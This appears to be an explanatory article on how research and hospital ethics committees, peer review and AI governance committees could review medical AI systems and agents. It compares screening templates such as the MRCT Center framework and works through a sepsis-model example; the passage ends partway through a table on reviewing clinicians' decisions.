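# How research and hospital ethics committees review AI systems: templates, decision logs, training and delay

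## The committees and the proposal that they review AI decisions

Hospitals, universities and other institutions appoint ethics committees to examine ethical questions in medical research or patient care. Members usually include clinicians, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and people from outside the institution. Some committees decide whether a study may go ahead, while others advise doctors, patients and relatives who disagree about treatment. Both kinds developed to review human decisions, such as a researcher's plan for an experiment or a doctor's plan for a patient.

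Artificial intelligence (AI) now contributes to many of those decisions. *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that hospitals are exploring or already using AI tools that interpret scans, predict sepsis, flag at-risk patients from physicians' notes and transcribe consultations. Developers are also building AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and can take actions, such as ordering a test, as well as advise. In March 2026 Bisson and co-authors proposed that "institutional ethics committees" examine the clinical decisions of such agents as rigorously as those of human practitioners. Several existing bodies could claim that role, and they differ considerably in what they review and what action they can take.

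### Four bodies that could review an AI system

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research with human participants before it starts. *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (Celie and Prager, 2016) traces the boards to a series of abusive experiments, including the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee, after which a 1974 law made the boards mandatory. The main federal regulation on human research, set out in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), lets a board approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The board may later suspend or terminate its approval if researchers ignore its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Hospital officials can still block an approved study, but they cannot authorize one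 that the board has not approved. Food and Drug Administration regulations, published in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), also let boards approve studies, require changes or refuse them.

That authority covers only research, so it ends when a hospital adopts a tool for ordinary care. Even within research, the board has to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a trial of a diagnostic agent would therefore weigh the risks to the patients in the trial, but arguably not how the agent might change medical practice if hundreds of hospitals bought it. The regulation also does not require any board member to understand AI. A board may invite an outside expert, but that person has no vote.

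A clinical ethics committee advises on ethical conflicts in patient care, for example when a family and a medical team disagree about continuing life support. It also teaches staff about ethics and helps to write hospital policy. Saint Joseph's University's *Hospital Ethics Committees* lists physicians, nurses, chaplains and legal counsel among the typical members. No federal law requires hospitals to have such a committee. According to Celie and Prager, the body that accredits many American hospitals asks only for a "mechanism" to address ethical conflicts, without specifying what that means. The committees spread anyway. About 1 percent of US hospitals had one in 1983, and a national survey 24 years later found a formal process for ethics consultation in every hospital with more than 400 beds.

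The American Medical Association advises clinical ethics committees to act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers". Nobody has to accept a committee's recommendation, but a physician who rejects one should explain why.

Peer review is the examination of a clinician's care by other clinicians, and it can cost a doctor clinical privileges. LSU Law Center's *Definitions and Reports (Sec. 11151)* reproduces the legal definition of privileges, which includes medical staff membership and the other circumstances under which a hospital permits a physician or other licensed practitioner to provide care. The U.S. Congress' *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* protects reviewers from most claims for damages if they make a reasonable effort to get the facts, reasonably believe that their action furthers good care, and treat the physician fairly. Fair treatment normally means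 notice and a hearing, at which the physician may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. A hospital can suspend a physician before the hearing if delay might put someone's health in imminent danger. It must report to the state's medical examiners any action that limits a physician's privileges for more than 30 days. NAMSS's *The Healthcare Quality Improvement Act*, a summary from an association of medical staff professionals, notes that the protection for reviewers covers only the review of physicians and dentists.

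The newest of the four is the AI governance committee, a hospital body that decides which AI tools the hospital buys, deploys, monitors and withdraws. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends that every healthcare organization set one up. The committee would screen proposed uses of AI against the organization's strategy and ethics, check new tools for regulatory approval, security and fit with other systems, and monitor them after deployment so that someone can intervene when problems arise. Michael Zimmer, a data ethicist at Marquette University, told Kusterbeck that information technology (IT) teams often make purchasing and implementation decisions instead. Ellison Weiner of Dartmouth College suggested to her that ethicists discuss the tools under evaluation with clinical leaders, IT staff and research and development teams.

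Alan Cossitt, a hospital chaplain who has also developed neural networks, had earlier made a similar proposal with a greater emphasis on ethics. In his essay for the Hastings Center, *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*, he observes that clinical ethics committees mostly handle individual patients' cases and rarely consider how a technology affects care at large. He therefore proposes a separate technology ethics committee alongside the clinical committee and the IRB. For any product, it would first ask whether the hospital should use it at all.

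| Body | What it examines | When | Powers | Who sits on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee (IRB) | Plans for research with human participants | Before the study starts, then at least yearly for studies that need full-board review, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains | Approve, require changes, refuse, suspend, terminate | At least five people, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone unaffiliated with the institution |
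| Clinical ethics committee | Ethical conflicts in a patient's care; hospital policy | When clinicians, patients or relatives ask for help | Advice only | Physicians, nurses, social workers, chaplains, an ethicist, a lawyer, an administrator, a community representative |
| Peer review committee | A clinician's competence and conduct | After the care, typically when a concern arises | Restrict, suspend or end clinical privileges, normally after notice and a hearing | Clinicians, often from the hospital's own medical staff |
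| AI governance committee | AI tools and proposals to use them | Before purchase or deployment, and during use | Admit, monitor and withdraw tools, as far as the hospital grants it that power | Up to the hospital; suggested members include clinical leaders, IT staff, developers and ethicists |

### System review and decision review

System review examines an AI system as a whole, usually before anyone uses it, while decision review examines what the system did in a particular patient's case. The two need different evidence because a system can perform well on average and still fail one patient badly, and a single bad outcome may not indicate a fault in the system.

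One example of system-level review comes from China, where the ethics committee of Xinghua City People's Hospital approved a study of HetMedAgent, a decision-support system that combines several AI agents. Under the terms described in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026), the researchers did not have to seek patients' consent because they used de-identified records of past patients. Clinicians kept the final say over diagnoses and treatment orders, with an unconditional right to override the system. Approval of a study does not settle whether a hospital should use the system on its wards.

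Decision review has no equally solid hospital example. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents the nearest one, a prototype agent called Decision2Care that can choose only from a predefined set of actions. At each stage, the agent records the evidence then available and the probability it assigned to each option. A reviewer can use this record to go through a missed diagnosis step by step, much as clinicians do at a morbidity and mortality conference, where hospital staff discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. The reviewer can also remove a test result from the chart and see whether the agent still reaches the same decision, which a conference cannot do with a human colleague. The developers evaluated the agent only on past cases, and they acknowledge that finding out how much case review costs and whether patients benefit would require studies in live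 use.

At present, the clinicians who receive AI recommendations do most of the checking of individual decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarizes an article by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, who argues that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise for this. He adds that they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over contrary information from other sources. Studies have found that clinicians often fail to notice that a model is flawed or biased, even with explanatory tools.

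One of Price's examples also shows why reviewing decisions cannot replace reviewing the system. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to pick up features of the original hospital's physical environment. Someone checking one X-ray at a time would have been unlikely to notice. Local testing of the whole system could reveal the fault, but smaller and poorer hospitals often lack the staff to do this. Price would rather have regulators evaluate systems on how they perform with little clinician oversight, and then have experts judge the systems by auditing random samples of their decisions.

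### What Bisson and co-authors propose

The proposal starts from a change in who makes the decision. Bisson and co-authors expect agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to take part in medical decisions soon with limited or no human oversight in real time. (A pilot in Utah already has an AI system renewing prescriptions.) They ask how the core principles of medical ethics can survive that change. The principles are beneficence (doing good for the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice. Their answer is "ethics by design", a framework of six interventions:

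1. Auditable ethical reasoning modules, which record the ethical considerations behind an agent's decision.
2. Explicit human override conditions, which set out when a human takes over from the agent.
3. Structured patient preference profiles, which put a patient's values and wishes into a form that an agent can use.
4. AI-specific ethics oversight tools, which help ethics committees examine what agents decide.
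5. Global benchmarking repositories, which collect ethical scenarios for testing and comparing agents.
6. Regulatory sandboxes, which let developers evaluate agents in real-world settings under a regulator's supervision.

The proposal's oversight tools concern committees most directly. The argument for them starts from the principle that a committee should review an AI agent's decisions as rigorously as a human practitioner's when the decisions are of the same kind. Committees need a record to review decisions after the event. The proposal's Ethical Reasoning Module would provide one by documenting the trade-offs in a case, such as between the likely benefit of a treatment and a patient's wish to avoid its side effects.

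Bisson and co-authors warn that the documented trade-offs "may be excessive" for a committee to work through. Software can easily record every consideration for every patient, whereas a busy doctor writes a short note and leaves out most of the reasoning. The authors therefore call for maintained tools, structured templates and training. A template is a fixed set of questions that a reviewer answers about each case, so members know what to look for in a long record and can compare cases. The tools need maintenance because developers update their models, and a tool that suited last year's agent may not suit the new version. Training is for members who know medicine or ethics but not AI.

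There is some tension between saving time and keeping reviews equally rigorous. A template saves time by directing reviewers to part of the record, so they don't read the rest. Whether the review is still as rigorous depends on how well the template's designers chose the questions, which only a trial could establish.

The viewpoint is about 1,500 words long, which leaves at most 250 for each intervention. It includes a pancreatic cancer case but reports no test of the tools, so it provides no evidence of how long a committee would need for a case or how often a template would expose a bad decision. One author works for a diagnostics company, which may gain or lose from the rules on medical AI. Independent evidence would be welcome, though this affiliation is no reason to dismiss the argument.

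Dinc, in another viewpoint from 2026, does not accept the starting point either. Dinc also wants agents to be auditable, but would limit their autonomy and keep humans in charge of them. If clinicians do stay in charge, a committee has less to catch afterwards. But if Price is right that clinicians oversee AI poorly, there is still a case for later review even where a human nominally approves every step.

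### Which committee is an "institutional ethics committee"?

The proposal gives the work to "institutional ethics committees", a term whose meaning varies by country. In the United States it usually means the clinical committee. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultation* (1997) used it this way when it reported estimates that 66 to 70 percent of hospitals had at least one. Moon's *Institutional Ethics Committees* (2019) likewise describes committees that educate health professionals, help write hospital policy and advise on patients' cases.

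In India the same words refer to the committee that reviews research. Shetty, Aithal and colleagues (2024), in *Academic Clinical Trials Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee*, studied one at a Mumbai hospital that received 2,400 studies for approval during the period they examined. The committee sent 94 administrative, 565 scientific and 216 ethical queries about 34 of these studies, all of them trials initiated by academics. They describe the committee's role since new national rules in 2019 as "quasi-regulatory". *Ethical guidelines for application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023), from India's medical research council (ICMR), includes a section for ethics committees on the review process. An Indian reader could reasonably think the proposal is meant for the committee that approves trials, while an American reader could think it is meant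 for the one that advises on patient care.

The choice of committee determines what happens when a reviewer finds a bad decision. A research ethics committee could halt a study of the agent, but under American rules it would have no authority once the agent moved into routine care, where Bisson and co-authors expect the problem to arise. A clinical ethics committee handles the relevant problems, which are conflicts of values in a patient's treatment. But it reviews only the cases people bring to it, just a few a year in a typical American hospital, and it cannot make anyone follow its advice. If "equal rigour" meant treating an agent exactly as this committee treats a doctor, most of the agent's decisions would not be reviewed.

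Peer review is closer to what the comparison with human practitioners suggests, because hospitals use it to judge whether a clinician's care was good enough. But its rules do not fit an AI agent. An AI system is not a licensed practitioner, so it holds no privileges that a hospital could restrict, and a right to cross-examine witnesses is of no use to it. The legal protection for reviewers would not obviously apply either, since Congress wrote it for the review of physicians. A peer review committee could still examine the doctor who relied on the agent, but if the agent works unsupervised, there may be no such doctor.

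The AI governance committee can take a faulty agent out of use, but in the published design it oversees systems and has no stated role in weighing the values at stake in an individual patient's care. A hospital adopting the proposal would probably have to divide the work between clinical ethicists, who would review the cases, and the governance committee, which would act on their findings. The hospital would also need a written rule requiring the governance committee to respond, because the ethicists' advice is not binding.

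## Reviewing an AI system before use: screening questions and templates

A research ethics committee has authority only over research with human participants, so the first question about any AI project is whether it legally counts as such research. In the United States, this depends on two definitions in the Common Rule, the federal regulation that gives IRBs their powers. Research is a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, that aims to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples by dealing with that person directly, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates. Information is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

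### Projects that never reach a board

Much of the work on medical AI falls outside these definitions. Developers often train a model on patients' records after someone else has removed names and other identifiers. Because the developers never interact with the patients and cannot readily identify them, the patients are not human subjects under the Common Rule. UC San Diego's slides on AI research (2025) give the example of training an algorithm on a de-identified dataset to detect bias. The data are about individuals, but the project involves no interaction, intervention, biological samples or identifiable private information.

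Hospitals also adapt AI tools to improve care on their own wards, which boards usually regard as quality improvement and not as research. Nor do boards see the tools that a hospital simply buys for everyday use. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, gives an example in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. A widely used algorithm for finding patients with complex health needs underestimated the future needs of Black patients. It lacked IRB oversight because its purpose was hospital case management. Cases like this matter because, as PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* argues, the most serious harm from AI research falls on the people to whom others later apply the system. (PRIM&R is a US association for people who work in research ethics.)

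Research that involves human subjects may still be exempt from most of the Common Rule. The exempt categories include some educational studies, brief and harmless behavioral interventions and, most importantly for AI, certain "secondary" research on information collected for another purpose. Researchers can use this last exemption if the information is publicly available, if they record it in a way that does not readily reveal who the subjects are, or if HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already governs its use.

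The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for research on medical devices, and software that diagnoses disease can be a device. These rules do not distinguish identifiable from de-identified data. As a result, according to *Research Involving Super Intelligence* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, researchers who use machine learning on human data to detect people who might develop a disease need IRB review even if all the data are de-identified, and even while they are still training the model. (The title follows an executive order that has federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence".) A developer who knows only the Common Rule could easily miss the need for review.

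### Proposals to change what triggers review

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, concluded in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. Regulators wrote the exemptions before large-scale data analysis was common. Patients have to give information to get care, so they have no real choice about whether researchers later use their records. Removing names protects them less than it once did, because researchers can identify people by combining datasets. Machine learning can also infer facts that people never disclosed. SACHRP asked whether researchers can in effect create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rules that protect real ones.

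On one point, SACHRP read the existing definition of research more strictly than some developers do. These developers argue that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research, because it produces a tool and not general knowledge. SACHRP accepted this only where nobody will use the algorithm beyond the original dataset. If the developers intend to apply it to other people or to data not yet collected, SACHRP saw their work as comparable to developing a diagnostic test and wanted the same degree of oversight. It also rejected the argument that pictures of faces taken from websites are not really "about" the people they show, because boards would have to settle that question for every dataset, a burden it thought unjustified.

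Even if more projects went to the boards, the review might not be thorough. SACHRP expected most AI studies needing review to count as minimal risk, meaning that the likely harm is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. Such studies can get expedited review, without a full board meeting, and the board would probably waive consent. Most boards would also read the rule against weighing long-range effects as excluding harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias, yet they may still count the expected benefits to society. SACHRP considered this unbalanced for a technology whose most important harms affect groups.

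The committee thought individual boards could do little to correct this, and it feared that leaving the matter to institutions would make protections uneven. It therefore asked the health secretary to re-examine what "identifiable" means, define private information more carefully, and issue guidance on weighing benefits and harms to groups when the department funds AI research. These recommendations are not binding, and SACHRP (2022) notes on its list of recommendations that its documents do not represent the department's official views or policies.

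*Governing AI-driven health research* (Friesen, Douglas-Jones, Marks and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the IRB model suits AI at all and recommends ways to adapt it. Phoebe Friesen, a biomedical ethicist at McGill University, told Relias Media that she and her co-authors would base review on risk and uncertainty rather than on whether a project is "research". They also want board members to have clear authority to approve or refuse studies and to make their decisions openly. This second recommendation is aimed particularly at technology companies' own review boards, many of which only advise and work out of public view.

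A risk test would have flagged the case-management algorithm for review, since a tool that influences care for large numbers of patients is risky whatever its users call it. But somebody would have to estimate the risk of every project, including hospital purchases that nobody now reports to a board, to decide which ones a board should see. The test would also need its own definitions. Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, cite Friesen and colleagues on the need to settle what counts as a participant, a risk, an intervention and even "AI research". Regulators would have to make the change, because an IRB cannot change the basis of its own authority.

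Margaret Levi of Stanford University and her colleagues would leave the IRB as it is and add a second process, which they call Ethics and Society Review. Researchers write a short statement of the problems their project could cause, such as misuse of the data by others, and how they would reduce them. Trained staff sort the statements, and a faculty panel discusses the more worrying ones with the researchers. Levi's group presented this as a precondition for research funding, so it could cover projects that involve no human subjects in the legal sense. It would not cover a hospital that buys a finished product. The separate process avoids one objection to widening the IRB's own role. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* mentions that some would say a board has no authority over what others later do with research.

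### The MRCT Center framework, step by step

For boards that have to work within the present rules, the most detailed procedure is the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The center, which works on the conduct of clinical trials, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs IRBs. Their task force included people from hospitals, universities, drug companies, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. A reviewer begins with seven questions:

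1. **Is the activity research?** If not, it generally needs no IRB review. Local quality improvement is not usually research, but it may become research if the hospital plans to apply the lessons more broadly.
2. **Does it involve human participants?** If not, it again generally needs no review.
3. **What is the AI for?** If it only helps to run the study, for example by transcribing interviews, the reviewer turns to a separate nine-item checklist. If the AI is the intervention, for example because it guides treatment, the reviewer goes on.
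4. **What do the researchers know about the algorithm?** The study plan should explain where the algorithm came from, what its makers intended it for, and whether the study uses it in that way. If the plan is vague, the reviewer asks for more, including evidence of validation.
5. **Has anyone analyzed the risks?** The reviewer looks for effects on clinical decisions, bias and loss of privacy. A study that poses more than minimal risk goes to the full board.
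6. **Is the study exempt?** If it is, the reviewer records the exemption and usually stops there.
7. **Does the study pose more than minimal risk?** If it does, the full board must review it. If not, it may qualify for expedited review.

The first two questions do not close the legal gap, because a "no" to either one normally ends the process. Question 2 could mislead a reviewer because it uses the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, and the FDA's requirements appear only in later parts of the framework. A reviewer with a diagnostic model trained on de-identified records might answer "no" and stop, although according to the NIH the project needs review. Checking the FDA rules before accepting that answer would be safer.

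The order of questions 5 and 6 has the opposite effect. A reviewer judges the risk before considering exemption, so a study that posed more than minimal risk would go to the full board even if it fitted an exempt category. This is stricter than the Common Rule, where the exemption for secondary research does not depend on the level of risk.

The reviewer next establishes which of three stages of development the AI has reached. Discovery is early work to build an algorithm, translation tests its accuracy and reliability, and deployment uses the tested system in a study where it could affect participants' care. The MRCT Center took these stages from a 2024 white paper by Tamiko Eto and two co-authors, and compares them roughly to the phases of a drug trial. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out the model again in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*. They argue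 that the depth of review should match a project's maturity and its potential effect on people, partly because AI moves risk from the individual research subject to larger populations.

Two technical questions apply at every stage. The first is whether the algorithm is "locked" or continues to learn from new data, since a learning algorithm may change after the board approves it. The second is whether someone could trace the data back to a person. The MRCT Center suggests that boards ask whether data are "linkable" as well as whether they are legally identifiable, because AI makes it easier to recognize people in data without names.

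For a study in which AI is the intervention, the reviewer finally works through 28 questions under six ethical headings:

- *Human agency and oversight* covers whether the AI acts unsupervised, and what would stop clinicians from deferring to it.
- *Technical robustness and safety* covers the system's limits, its validation, and the response to unexpected events.
- *Privacy, confidentiality and data governance* includes the awkward fact that researchers cannot take a person's data back out of an algorithm after that person withdraws.
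- *Transparency* covers how far anyone can explain the AI's decisions, and what participants will learn about it.
- *Representativeness and fairness* covers whether the training data resemble the patients on whom clinicians will use the system, and whether people without a smartphone or internet access can take part.
- *Informed consent* covers plain-language explanations of the AI and of later uses of the data. It also includes the question whether to ask for consent where the law would allow a waiver.

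The framework has no scores or pass mark. If a board learns that a model was less accurate for one group of patients, it still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

### One sepsis model, reviewed three times

Suppose researchers at a university hospital want to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, several hours before doctors would normally recognize it. Their model uses patients' vital signs and laboratory results. How the model should be reviewed depends greatly on how it will be used.

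The researchers first build the model from the records of past patients. If they intend to publish it or share it with other hospitals, the work is research. If they want it only for their own wards, the MRCT Center's comment on quality improvement suggests the work is not research, whereas SACHRP's argument suggests it is, because the hospital would apply the model to future patients. The board should settle this early because the rest of the review depends on it.

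The answer to question 2 depends on who prepares the data. If the researchers open the records themselves, the patients are human subjects, but the project probably qualifies for the secondary-research exemption. If another department removes the identifiers first, the project involves no human subjects under the Common Rule. Removing them properly is hard because a sepsis model needs the time of each measurement, and dates can help identify a patient. On the NIH's reading of the FDA rules, the project needs IRB review in either case because the model predicts a disease.

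Because no patient's treatment is at stake yet, a reviewer using the discovery questions would look mainly at where the records came from, whether patients agreed to this kind of use or a waiver covers it, what agreements govern any outside data, and how easily someone could re-identify a patient by combining datasets.

**Silent running.** The researchers then connect the model to the hospital's live records. It calculates a risk score for each current patient, but the doctors and nurses do not see the scores. The researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The framework has no separate category for silent running, which fits best under translation.

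The board now needs to know how the researchers will measure false alarms and missed cases, and whether they will measure them separately for different patient groups. It also has to ask whether the study needs an Investigational Device Exemption, the FDA's route for testing an unapproved device. If the scores remain hidden, the main risk is still to privacy, and expedited review may be enough.

A silent test can create an ethical problem, however. A researcher may see a very high score for a patient whom nobody is treating for sepsis. Telling the doctors could save the patient, but it would end the silent test for that patient and could lead to needless treatment if the model is wrong. The framework includes a question about giving participants clinically relevant results, but places it under deployment. A board would do well to ask it before the silent test produces any scores. One workable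 answer is to delay the researchers' access to the scores until the scores can no longer affect care.

**Used to alter treatment.** In the third study, a high score triggers an alert advising the medical team to consider antibiotics. A false alarm could now lead to unnecessary drugs, while a low score could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have acted. A board would probably find more than minimal risk and send the study to a full meeting.

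The software's legal status also becomes important. US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must display or analyze medical information, support a professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. A model that reads the continuous signal from a heart monitor would fail the first criterion, and one that gives only a number, without reasons, would struggle to meet the last.

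For deployment, the reviewer asks who checks an alert before anyone acts on it, what training the nurses receive, and whether the model is locked. If the model keeps learning, the researchers should state in advance what drop in performance would bring the study back to the board. The MRCT Center leaves the review schedule to the board and the researchers. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* proposes reviews every three or six months for the riskiest trials with children, including those that use learning algorithms without established safety data.

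If the trial succeeds and the hospital adopts the model for routine use, the answer to question 1 becomes "no" and the IRB's role ends. However, more patients will then depend on the model than at any earlier stage.

### Shorter forms and what they require

The MRCT Center's document runs to 32 pages. Several institutions use shorter forms, which differ mostly in when a team must complete them and what follows from the answers. Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023), in *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, tried out eight supplementary questions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The University of Rochester's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025) covers AI in care and teaching as well as research. In Canada, the University of British Columbia's research ethics board for children's and women's health has a longer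 form, CW REB's *Research Ethics Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Application Submission Checklist* (2026). An undated Australian questionnaire, NHMRC's *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence*, bears the name of the National Health and Medical Research Council. (A French and South African checklist has a different purpose, the training of committee members.)

| Instrument | Length | Who completes it | When it applies | What follows |
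|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCT Center | 7 screening questions, tables for each stage, 28 ethical questions | IRB reviewers | Research protocols that involve AI | No review, exemption, expedited review or full board |
| Makridis and colleagues (Veterans Affairs) | 8 questions, some with follow-ups | Researchers, for the IRB to read | AI projects that come before the IRB | No fixed consequence; the board can ask for more |
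| University of Rochester | 27 items, 10 of them "critical safeguards" | Teams developing or deploying AI | Early, before implementation | A pause and an ethics consultation if answers cross a threshold |
| CW REB (British Columbia) | 30 prompts under 7 headings | Study teams | New algorithms, or systems that apply their outputs to clinical decisions; three exemptions | Part of the application; the board may first send it to an AI working group |
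| NHMRC (Australia) | 8 questions, most with several parts | Researchers, for the committee to read | Any "non-routine" use of AI in research | The committee considers the answers with the application |

Only the University of Rochester tells teams what to do based on their answers. Teams answer each item "yes", "no" or "unclear". The university recommends that they pause and consult if they mark more than two items in any section "no" or "unclear". A single "no" to a critical safeguard, such as a clear way for a human to override the AI, should stop the project immediately.

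The rule wrongly assumes that "yes" is always the reassuring answer. One critical item is whether the AI uses "sensitive attributes" such as race or gender to make predictions. A sepsis team whose model uses none of these would truthfully answer "no" and have to stop. The team would also answer "no" when asked whether its tool gives medical advice to patients, predicts a stigmatized condition or targets vulnerable groups. Those three answers fall in one section, so they would trigger the other pause rule even if the team had planned every safety test on the list. A tool that did all three would avoid those "no" answers. Rewording the items so that "no" always signals a problem would fix this.

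The British Columbia form is closer to a statistical review. Study teams must explain how they chose the study's size, how they will handle missing data and how reliable the labels in the training data are. Label reliability is important for sepsis because an old record shows when a doctor recognized the illness, which may have begun hours earlier. Teams also report the model's discrimination (whether it gives higher scores to patients who later develop sepsis) and its calibration (whether about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent develop it). They must say who will monitor the algorithm after deployment and how difficult that will be. One prompt covers incidental findings, so a team planning a silent trial might have to decide in advance what to do about an alarming score.

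CW REB excuses three kinds of project from the full form: those that use an off-the-shelf AI tool for work that ordinary data analysis software used to do, those in a sponsored study whose sponsor controls the AI under a contract, and those that mainly collect data for a sponsor who takes legal responsibility for the data. Teams on these projects still have to document their situation in a simplified way. The first exemption makes sense as a judgement about risk. The other two depend on who is legally responsible, which is a poor guide to whether an algorithm could hurt a participant.

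The NHMRC questionnaire in Australia covers more uses of AI than the British Columbia checklist. Researchers have to answer it for non-routine uses, which range from automation, such as sending reminders to participants or cleaning data, through generating text or hypotheses, to using AI as an intervention. Routine use means AI inside everyday software such as email and search engines. A Canadian team that cleaned its data with an off-the-shelf AI tool would probably be exempt from the British Columbia checklist, while an Australian team doing the same would have to answer the questionnaire. The NHMRC expects the boundary between routine and non-routine use to move, perhaps "from month to month", as unusual tools become ordinary. It also tells committees not to extend the guide to the development or testing of AI that would not otherwise count as human research, so the gap around de-identified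 data may remain in Australia too.

Some of the Australian questions are unusually practical. If researchers will enter participants' data into an outside company's AI system, they must say whether the company keeps the data and whether it will train models on them. They must also say who on the team has the skills to judge the AI's outputs and how that person will check them before they affect anyone.

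The Veterans Affairs questions are the shortest of the group. Researchers must state whether the AI informs human decisions, drives decisions under human oversight, or acts with no oversight, a distinction that matters for AI agents. Other questions reflect the department's particular concerns, such as how a company that profits from veterans' data will give something back.

More forms are appearing. The University of Washington now requires an AI supplement with IRB applications for research that its guidance covers. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) collects details about AI when researchers first apply, without changing what the board expects of them. PRIM&R's *Big Data IRB Collaborative* formed because its members saw a lack of guidance, and its products include a worksheet for deciding whether reusing data involves human subjects. There is still no standard approach. Huang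 (2026), a radiology researcher who reviews for Emory University's IRB, described institutions' approaches as still evolving in an August talk, *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*.

### What the Veterans Affairs pilot found

A template could measurably improve a review by helping reviewers agree with each other more often or find problems that reviewers without it miss. No published study appears to have tested either effect for any of the five instruments in the table. The closest is the Veterans Affairs pilot, whose results Makridis and colleagues reported in 2023.

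The pilot took place in Washington, D.C., Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. One case described in detail was a study of a blood test for lung cancer. The sponsor's name and the project's name both contained "AI", but it was unclear from the study plan whether the test or the use of patients' scans involved machine learning. The board applied the supplementary questions and, after several rounds of messages with the sponsor and the local investigators, learned that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from one site and tried another, where the project eventually closed as well.

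The questions seem to have exposed a sponsor who could not describe its own study clearly. This reading fits the facts better than that of Makridis and colleagues, who say the questions prevented a potential risk from AI. Exposing an unclear description is useful, but it is little evidence that reviewers would find an actual fault in an algorithm.

The other evidence comes from Kansas City, where reviewers had used the questions for four of the seven AI-related studies that had gone through the IRB. Vikas Singh, a neurologist on that board, said that reviewers had not previously examined projects "from an AI perspective" and that the questions had helped them do so. No investigator had objected. According to the abstract, the questions also speed up review and improve reviewers' attitudes, but the article reports no review times, survey scores or comparison with reviewers who lacked the questions.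 Several authors worked for the department's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, which funded the research and hosted the pilot.

A proper test of the template would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could write a dozen study plans and hide known faults in some of them, such as a training set that leaves out older patients. Two groups of IRB members would then review the plans, one with the template and one without. The researchers could compare the members' decisions and count the faults each group found. They should also count false alarms, since a long list of questions may lead reviewers to object to harmless projects.

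### Do checklists replace judgement?

Without such a test, it is hard to dismiss the main objection to these forms, which is that a checklist can turn an ethical question into a clerical one. The reviewer confirms that the applicant has filled in the box on bias without asking whether the answer is any good. Applicants learn which phrases satisfy the board and copy them from one application to the next. The list also directs attention to the dangers its writers thought of, so a new kind of danger may get less attention than it would in an open discussion.

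Most people who write the forms say they never intended them to decide anything. Rochester describes its checklist as an early screen to "spark reflection and conversation", and "not a full ethics review". Makridis and colleagues likewise present the Veterans Affairs questions as a way to start a dialogue with researchers, not as a set of rules. The MRCT Center advises boards to consult experts when they meet a question they do not understand. These statements describe how the writers hope boards will use the forms, but a board with a long agenda may use them differently.

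Jackson, the Utah pathologist, points out that IRB members may not know the right questions to ask about a system whose workings they cannot see. A member who has never heard of a learning algorithm will not think to ask whether the model will change during the trial, even if they have good judgement about risk and consent. Singh's account of the Kansas City board suggests that this happens in practice. A list of questions helps such members raise issues they would otherwise miss.

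The strength of the objection therefore depends on the form's design. It is most serious when the answers alone determine the outcome. Under Rochester's pause rules, for example, a team that followed the instructions mechanically would halt a model for ignoring race, a mistake that someone exercising judgement would notice at once. The risk is lower with the British Columbia and Australian forms, because researchers must explain their answers in sentences and the board must decide whether the explanations are convincing. The board still needs at least one member, or an outside adviser, who can recognize a bad answer about calibration or missing data.

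## How clinicians' decisions are reviewed, and what equal rigour means for AI

Screening forms cover whole AI systems. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) ask ethics committees to review AI decisions about individual patients with "the same rigor they use to review human practitioners' actions". How strict that standard is depends on how rigorously hospitals now review human decisions.

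### How hospitals review a clinician's decision

Hospitals have several ways of examining a clinician's work, and each starts for a different reason.

| Form of review | Trigger | Evidence | Standard | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of a chart | A complaint, a bad outcome or a routine sample | The patient's record, sometimes with the clinician's own account | What a competent colleague would have done, in the reviewer's judgement | Feedback, retraining or restricted privileges |
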